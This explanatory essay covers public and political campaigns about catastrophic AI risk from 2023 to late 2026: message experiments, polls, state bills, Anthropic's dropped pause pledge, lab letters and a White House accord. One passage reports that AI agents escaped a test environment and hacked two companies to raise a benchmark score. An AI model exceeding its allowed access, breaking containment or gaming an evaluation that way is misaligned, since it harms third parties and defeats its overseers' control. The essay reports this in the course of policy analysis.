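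The claim about personal reference has the most evidence behind it, though little of it concerns AI. It began with the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a distant risk could be made personal. Their software asks people about their lives, drafts a scenario set in those lives, and suggests phrases as they write the rest of the story. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the subject and another used the software to write about something unrelated.

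| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with reading a story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

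The units are standard deviations, so if answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.36 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64 percent of the people who only read a story. The risk felt closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but support for action rose clearly only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides the parties less. Effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. Like satellite attacks, catastrophic AI risk is unfamiliar to many people, but it may become as partisan as science funding.

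Other evidence on personal stories is mixed. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future, sent by either an unnamed person or the parent's own future child. Both kinds of letter increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a test of stories about AI harms, in which the most compelling concerned one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented and set in the future, while the rest came from news reports. A harm that has not happened can therefore hold people's attention if the story has a victim, though the letters were meant to do more than hold attention.

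### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measured what people said just after a single message, and a climate study shows that such answers can mislead. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial among more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Advertisements that urged people to act did better than polite requests, although focus groups had said they preferred the polite ones, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Trippenbach and colleagues relied on people's own judgement of what would move them, so their ranking could be wrong in the same way. Social Change Lab's petition is better evidence, but signing takes only a few seconds.

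Real campaigns provide a rough check on the experiments. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest to date, in London in February 2026. A petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the experiments.

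Experiments that show people a warning once also leave out much of a real campaign, in which campaigners repeat the message for months, friends discuss it, and opponents reply. Repetition could strengthen a warning of extinction by making it familiar, or weaken it if the predicted date passes and nothing happens.

Several of the researchers had a stake in their results. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a co-author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. Their paper recommends the kind of campaigns such organisations could run. But they worry about catastrophe themselves, so they probably did not want extinction to score poorly. Social Change Lab lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors on its page on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects. The fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising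 around data centres and AI, so a finding that environmental harm moves people most is convenient for the fund. On the same page, Social Change Lab warns that messages which work in an experiment may fail in real life. Hoes, by contrast, found that extinction warnings did not distract people, despite having dismissed them as "sci-fi doom", according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

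Both experiments also predate the Hugging Face incident and the industry's warnings of September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025. Social Change Lab ran its trial while Grok was undressing women in photographs, when anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages fail partly because nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. The August dial tests suggest that even a partial precedent reduces this problem, so either experiment might give a different ranking if repeated now.

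### Did concern fall by half?

By one account, the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Polls of Americans in September 2026 found that 63 percent saw AI as a risk to humanity. If both figures measured the same thing, concern would have fallen sharply and then recovered within about three years.

Concern about loss of control probably did not collapse. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and a single survey cannot measure a change over two years. The 67 percent must come from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question in different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, using the Seismic survey and a British government survey from 2023, write that concern held steady at around 60 percent. A fall would have supported their argument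 that warnings of catastrophe were failing, so they had no reason to hide one.

The September figure does not show a surge either. It covers only Americans and came after the summer's incidents. A "risk to humanity" is also broader than loss of control, since respondents may be thinking of weapons, unemployment or the decline of human relationships. Comparing questions from earlier polls shows how much wording can change the answer.

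| Who and when | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| Americans, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% agreed |
| Americans, 2023 | Humanity will be able to control powerful AI | 57.2% agreed |
| British adults, after 2023 | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |

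Kestin and Soares cite the July 2023 poll, which YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. The next two results come from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least one respondent in 20 agreed both that AI would probably wipe out humanity and that humanity would be able to control it. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. When the British survey offered no statement to agree with, AI came far behind climate change (58 percent) and nuclear and similar weapons (42 percent).

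Polls appear to show overwhelming support for slower AI development. Gallup found in October 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89 percent of 1,928 British adults polled in late 2025 agreed that AI products should wait until they are "proved to be safe", even if that meant delay. That majority is unsurprising, since few people would argue for releasing unsafe products. On a more demanding question in the same poll, nearly three in four respondents would limit or forbid certain uses of AI for moral or social reasons, even where those uses help the economy. This is support for a moral framing over an economic one, though the question did not specify a use or the economic cost of restricting it.

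### Agreement, salience and votes

People can agree that an issue is important and still rank others above it, so ranking is a harder test of concern than agreement. In the 2023 American survey, 72.4 percent agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world. In Seismic's survey two years later, people in five countries ranked problems against each other, and AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

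Votes are even harder to move. In an invented example, 63 of every 100 voters think that AI threatens humanity, but only four of them rank it above every other issue, and two of those four would have chosen the same candidate anyway. The issue therefore changes two votes in 100, which can decide a close race but gives a legislator with a safe seat little reason to risk attack ads from the industry.

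*UK Compass*, a 2026 report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. The survey included extra voters from battleground constituencies, where a small shift in votes matters most. But people who have just answered a series of questions about AI may give it more weight than they will when they vote and also have the cost of living and immigration to consider.

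The American elections of November 2026 do not show whether warnings of catastrophe move voters. Democrats won the House, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the candidates who wanted rules for AI came from more than one party. To learn how many votes the issue moved, a pollster would have to ask voters what decided their choice, then compare districts where candidates fought over AI with similar districts where they did not. The clearest cases of an AI project deciding an election are still local, such as the council election over Amazon's data centre in Warrenton, Virginia. Those voters were judging a building near their homes, so a candidate who promised to prevent extinction could not count on their support.

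## What campaigns about catastrophic risk have changed so far

Voters have not yet shown that they will reward a candidate for promising to prevent an AI catastrophe, but since 2023 companies and governments have made decisions that they justified at least partly by that risk. The usual checks apply to these decisions: whether the campaigning or the decision came first, what reasons people gave at the time, what the decision-makers gave up, and whether they kept to their decisions.

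### Two letters and three bills

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company of his own that March. No company stopped training in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor.

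Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, though they had not signed the first letter. The statement blamed nobody and proposed no remedy, so they could agree with it without changing anything at their companies.

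In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. These steps followed the warnings about catastrophic risk, but also the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which would have forced governments to respond somehow. Only Biden's order had legal force, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Britain and the United States also founded institutes to test models, but both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

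In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener tried to turn warnings about catastrophic risk into law with SB 1047, a bill co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Wiener presented it more as common-sense safety testing, which the largest companies had already promised to do, than as protection against extinction. After objections from companies, including Anthropic, legislators dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalty for lying to regulators, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models based on their cost, regardless of how people used them.

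Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended transparency, under the slogan "trust but verify", and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around that idea. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, likened safeguards on AI to seat belts and airbags. Governor Hochul signed the Act only after the legislature's leaders agreed to weaken it.

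| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden; large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks | As in SB 53; the version that first passed had forbidden it |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
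| Reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; first version $10 million, then $30 million |

The main duties in SB 53 fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's yearly revenue. The law mostly requires what these companies were already doing. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The campaign's main legal achievement in the United States was to make such documents compulsory. In the EU, developers of the largest models must also reduce the risks they find.

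### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop training and releasing models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, until it had strong enough safeguards. No American law contains such a requirement. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties. First, it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time a laboratory trial could give better evidence, stronger models were available. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND study that called protection against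 the most capable government hackers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, show that the pledge had been weaker than it looked. A footnote to the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

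Williams and Freund describe three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause when necessary, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and use the exception. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They think the third was best, but concede that a real pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted governments to act, which a published risk report will not do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word.

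On the same day, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company gave up the pause pledge but then refused, at great expense, to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A pause would have been a larger sacrifice because it would have stopped Anthropic's main business. Anthropic can also keep Claude out of mass surveillance whatever OpenAI does, whereas stopping its own training while everyone else continued would hardly make the world safer.

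SB 53, which had been in force for eight weeks, did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its safety framework. The law lets a company do so at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had in any case set out its legal duties in a separate document.

### From a breach to an accord

The industry's public position changed over the next five months. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier lab to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

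On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. About a week later Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

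On 28 July staff at the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", but did not ask for a slowdown yet, according to the summary by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the idea and similarly placed the need "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

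The signatories said that competition prevented any one laboratory from slowing alone. Invented profits for two identical labs show why. The figures, in billions of dollars, are what the first lab earns:

| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| First lab races | 10 | 14 |
| First lab slows | 4 | 9 |

Suppose that staff, customers and legislators can impose an expected loss of 2 on a lab that races. If its rival races, the lab still does better by racing, which earns 10 − 2 = 8, than by slowing, which earns 4. If both slowed, each would earn 9, so both would prefer that to racing each other. But each would be tempted to break an agreement to slow, because racing against a rival that has slowed earns 14 − 2 = 12. Pressure that is too weak to make one company slow down alone can therefore make all of them willing to accept a common rule, as long as somebody can check who is obeying it.

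The letter's requests were modest, and in September one of the insiders went much further. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

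Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had become much better at building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt in the attack, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

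He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government help, because competitors who agree to restrict what they make may break antitrust law. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a coordinated slowdown the same day.

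Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. At his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His advisers and allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

Sixteen days later Trump hosted technology executives, including Amodei, at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors, and give independent board members a supervising role. They also agreed to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*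 (2026). Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", and Amodei described it as only "a start". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In December 2026 the White House set dates for the companies' safety pledges. By 31 December, each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force in charge, had called Anthropic a hostile party that spring.

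The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and none of his second. At the end of November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, government power to block dangerous training, and a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives the delay more prominence than the laws Amodei wants. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

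The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always control AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The G20 decides by consensus, so the compact would face the same obstacle as the talks on autonomous weapons. Even if it succeeded, the result would be weaker, because G20 declarations do not bind members.

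### Words, promises, laws and pauses

| Decision | Kind | What it required | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | Words | Nothing | No lab paused |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Voluntary commitment | Stopping if safeguards fell behind | Dropped in February |
| SB 53, 2025 | Binding law | Published frameworks, incident reports | In force |
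| RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding law | Much the same | Starts in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's halt to training, July 2026 | Actual pause | Delay to its own models | Over |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Actual pause, self-imposed | A short delay between models | In use |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Safety teams, auditors, board review | First deadline on 31 December |
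| The labs' proposals and Britain's compact, November 2026 | Words | Nothing yet | No bill or agreement |

This table omits the longest compulsory interruption because no campaign asked for it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return 19 days later, on 1 July, Lawfare reported. OpenAI's halt may not belong in the table, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has ordinary reasons to stop regardless of what campaigners say.

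The laws have lasted best, though one has been in force for less than a year and the other is not yet in force. They also required the least of the companies. No law or agreement in the table limits how powerful a model may become.

### Why the shift came in 2026

Executives who ignored the pause letter were asking for a slowdown three years later. Campaigners say their moral argument finally persuaded the executives, but there are four other possible explanations.

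The Hugging Face breach came a week before the staff letter and seven weeks before Amodei's essay, and both Altman and Amodei named it as a reason. But it cannot have started the change, because Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a way to pause. It also seems unlikely that more than a thousand people at rival companies agreed on a text, which OpenAI helped word, within seven days of the news. The breach probably added signatures and support to a plan that already existed.

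Judging by Coxon's audience, insiders were more persuasive than outsiders. The president's allies evidently took him seriously. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own. Yet the heads of three leading labs had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and AI development did not slow. Insiders made a difference when they could point to an incident and request a remedy.

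Fear of cyberattacks best explains what the government did, and a government can have that fear without believing that AI threatens extinction. The White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models by early May, before any of the autumn's warnings. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces this to models that find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Mythos. The accord also fits this explanation, since its most specific promise concerns hacking, which had already happened, while Trump was dismissing other dangers as things that would not happen.

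Commercial interest is harder to assess. A leading company loses little from a slowdown that also binds its rivals, and may gain if the slowdown keeps them behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Anthropic also did not sign a July letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later it responded by calling for a crackdown on rivals who train models on the outputs of others, though it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. But commercial interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic let outsiders in and delayed its own models before anyone else had agreed to. Six staff of the evaluation group METR began work inside the company in October. These steps are much smaller sacrifices than a pause would be, so they are modest evidence of sincerity.

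The campaigners played a similar role to the researchers who measured bias in facial recognition before June 2020. The campaigners did not cause the shock, but the vocabulary of pausing, the safety frameworks and the groups able to inspect a lab were already available when it came. Amodei took the name of his plan from the staff letter and linked to the 2023 pause letter, though only to say that it had come too early.

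### Capture, distraction and hypocrisy

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The reasoning is that a $20 million audit is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but ruinous for a small one, so a rule that treats both alike protects the large one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on everyone, and says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

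SB 53 partly addresses this complaint by reserving its main duties for large companies. The industry also fought SB 1047, which suggests that it did not expect such rules mainly to benefit it. The charge of capture fits the accord better than the proposed laws. The companies promised to police themselves, faced no penalty for failing, and won the president's renewed support for data centres. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. The donation does not prove an exchange, since Trump had his own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

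A different group of critics thinks that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by drawing attention away from present harms. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds. They wanted attention to harms that existing companies were causing, such as exploited workers, copied data and a growing concentration of power. Survey experiments suggest that warnings of extinction do not reduce the public's concern about such harms. Legislators have also continued to address them. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on AI, including ones on deepfakes and the digital copying of actors.

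The critics have a stronger case about the White House. The executives who stood beside Trump in September had promised to control their models, and the accord included nothing about workers, biased software or the neighbours of data centres. People who warn of a catastrophe have more influence over which harms the president hears about when they also run the companies.

The charge of hypocrisy is the easiest to document. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products designed to act more independently, while the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion, and its draft prospectus, leaked that week, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could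 "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The labs can reply that if one of them stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. The payoff table above shows that this problem is real, but every participant in a race can make the same argument. Williams and Freund argued in the spring that if collective action was the obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation, which it has since done. A company that keeps building while it warns of danger may be right about the danger, but its conduct gives legislators an easy reason to doubt the warning.

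### Persuading legislators or rousing the public

In late 2024 the small staff of ControlAI, a British campaign group, began writing to and meeting members of the Westminster and devolved parliaments to explain the risk of human extinction from AI. By May 2025 one adviser, Leticia García Martínez, had briefed more than 70 of them, and by the group's count more than a third of those had publicly backed its campaign. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

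This is a remarkable result for a few people's work, and it shows that the argument does not put off politicians who hear it in person. But ControlAI chose whom to approach, and those who accepted a meeting were probably more open than their colleagues. A hundred supporters is about 6 percent of the members of those parliaments. Signing also commits them to very little, while a British bill needs the support of the government, which controls most of the time in the House of Commons. Labour promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto but has not introduced one, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

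The second route builds mass pressure through harms that people already feel, such as electricity bills, lost work and dangerous chatbots. It mobilizes voters and has led to laws, but mostly about those harms, and the people who win these laws can then stop campaigning.

Campaigns against data centres and campaigns about catastrophic risk briefly overlapped in 2026. Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, said after Coxon's resignation that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The White House faced both kinds of pressure in September. Data centres were hurting Republicans before the midterm elections, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of Americans worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The administration made only a small concession on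 each issue, responding to concerns about harm with voluntary audits and to opposition to data centres with a promise that companies would make their new neighbours "happy".

Congress may offer a better test in 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January, Parekh notes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want strict rules and Trump to be ready to veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill on children's safety might get that many votes, but a limit on the pace of AI research would need many Republicans to defy the president over a danger he says is imaginary.

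### What stands in for the missing leverage

Staff are the one group that clearly has leverage. The labs depend on a few thousand scarce specialists, and over a thousand of them have signed a letter. But they addressed it to the government, with their managers' approval, and did not threaten to leave. Anthropic lost one researcher when Coxon resigned. Staff leverage may also be shrinking. In June Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. If AI does more of the research as well, a strike by researchers would stop less of it, so anyone who hopes to use that threat has a reason to use it soon.

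Customers who objected to the Pentagon's terms could switch to Claude, but people who object to the race towards more powerful models have no similar option, because every leading chatbot comes from a company taking part in it. Business customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Companies that let AI agents into their systems now have reason to ask whether the agents will stay within the limits set for them, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. A developer that has to bear that risk itself faces higher expected losses from an accident. But buyers and insurers care about losses they might have to pay for, so their pressure would not extend to extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim.

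Campaigns about catastrophic risk have no victims to testify, because the catastrophe has not happened. The nearest substitutes are two hacked companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which were surprisingly effective examples in the summer's debate. But a hacked company has less moral force than a bereaved parent. Near misses also lose their effect if they keep ending without serious damage, so a campaign that relies on them needs either a worse incident or a quick response to the last one.

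Nobody outside government can veto a training run. Local boards can refuse a data centre, but a developer can usually build elsewhere. The Commerce Department's order in June showed that the American government can use export rules to take a finished model off the market within a day, but officials who regard slowing down as losing to China are unlikely to use that power to slow the whole industry. Amodei's proposed law would create a proper veto by letting the government block training it judged too dangerous. For now, the labs' own managers come closest to having a veto, and in February they gave up their one formal promise to use it.

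Stigma worked against blinding lasers because hardly anyone wanted to be seen defending them. Campaigners have tried to attach the same stigma to superintelligence, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They have had some success inside the industry, where Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. On the day of the accord, however, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The government now uses the term for everything from tax software to hurricane forecasts, which makes it harder for campaigners to stigmatize.
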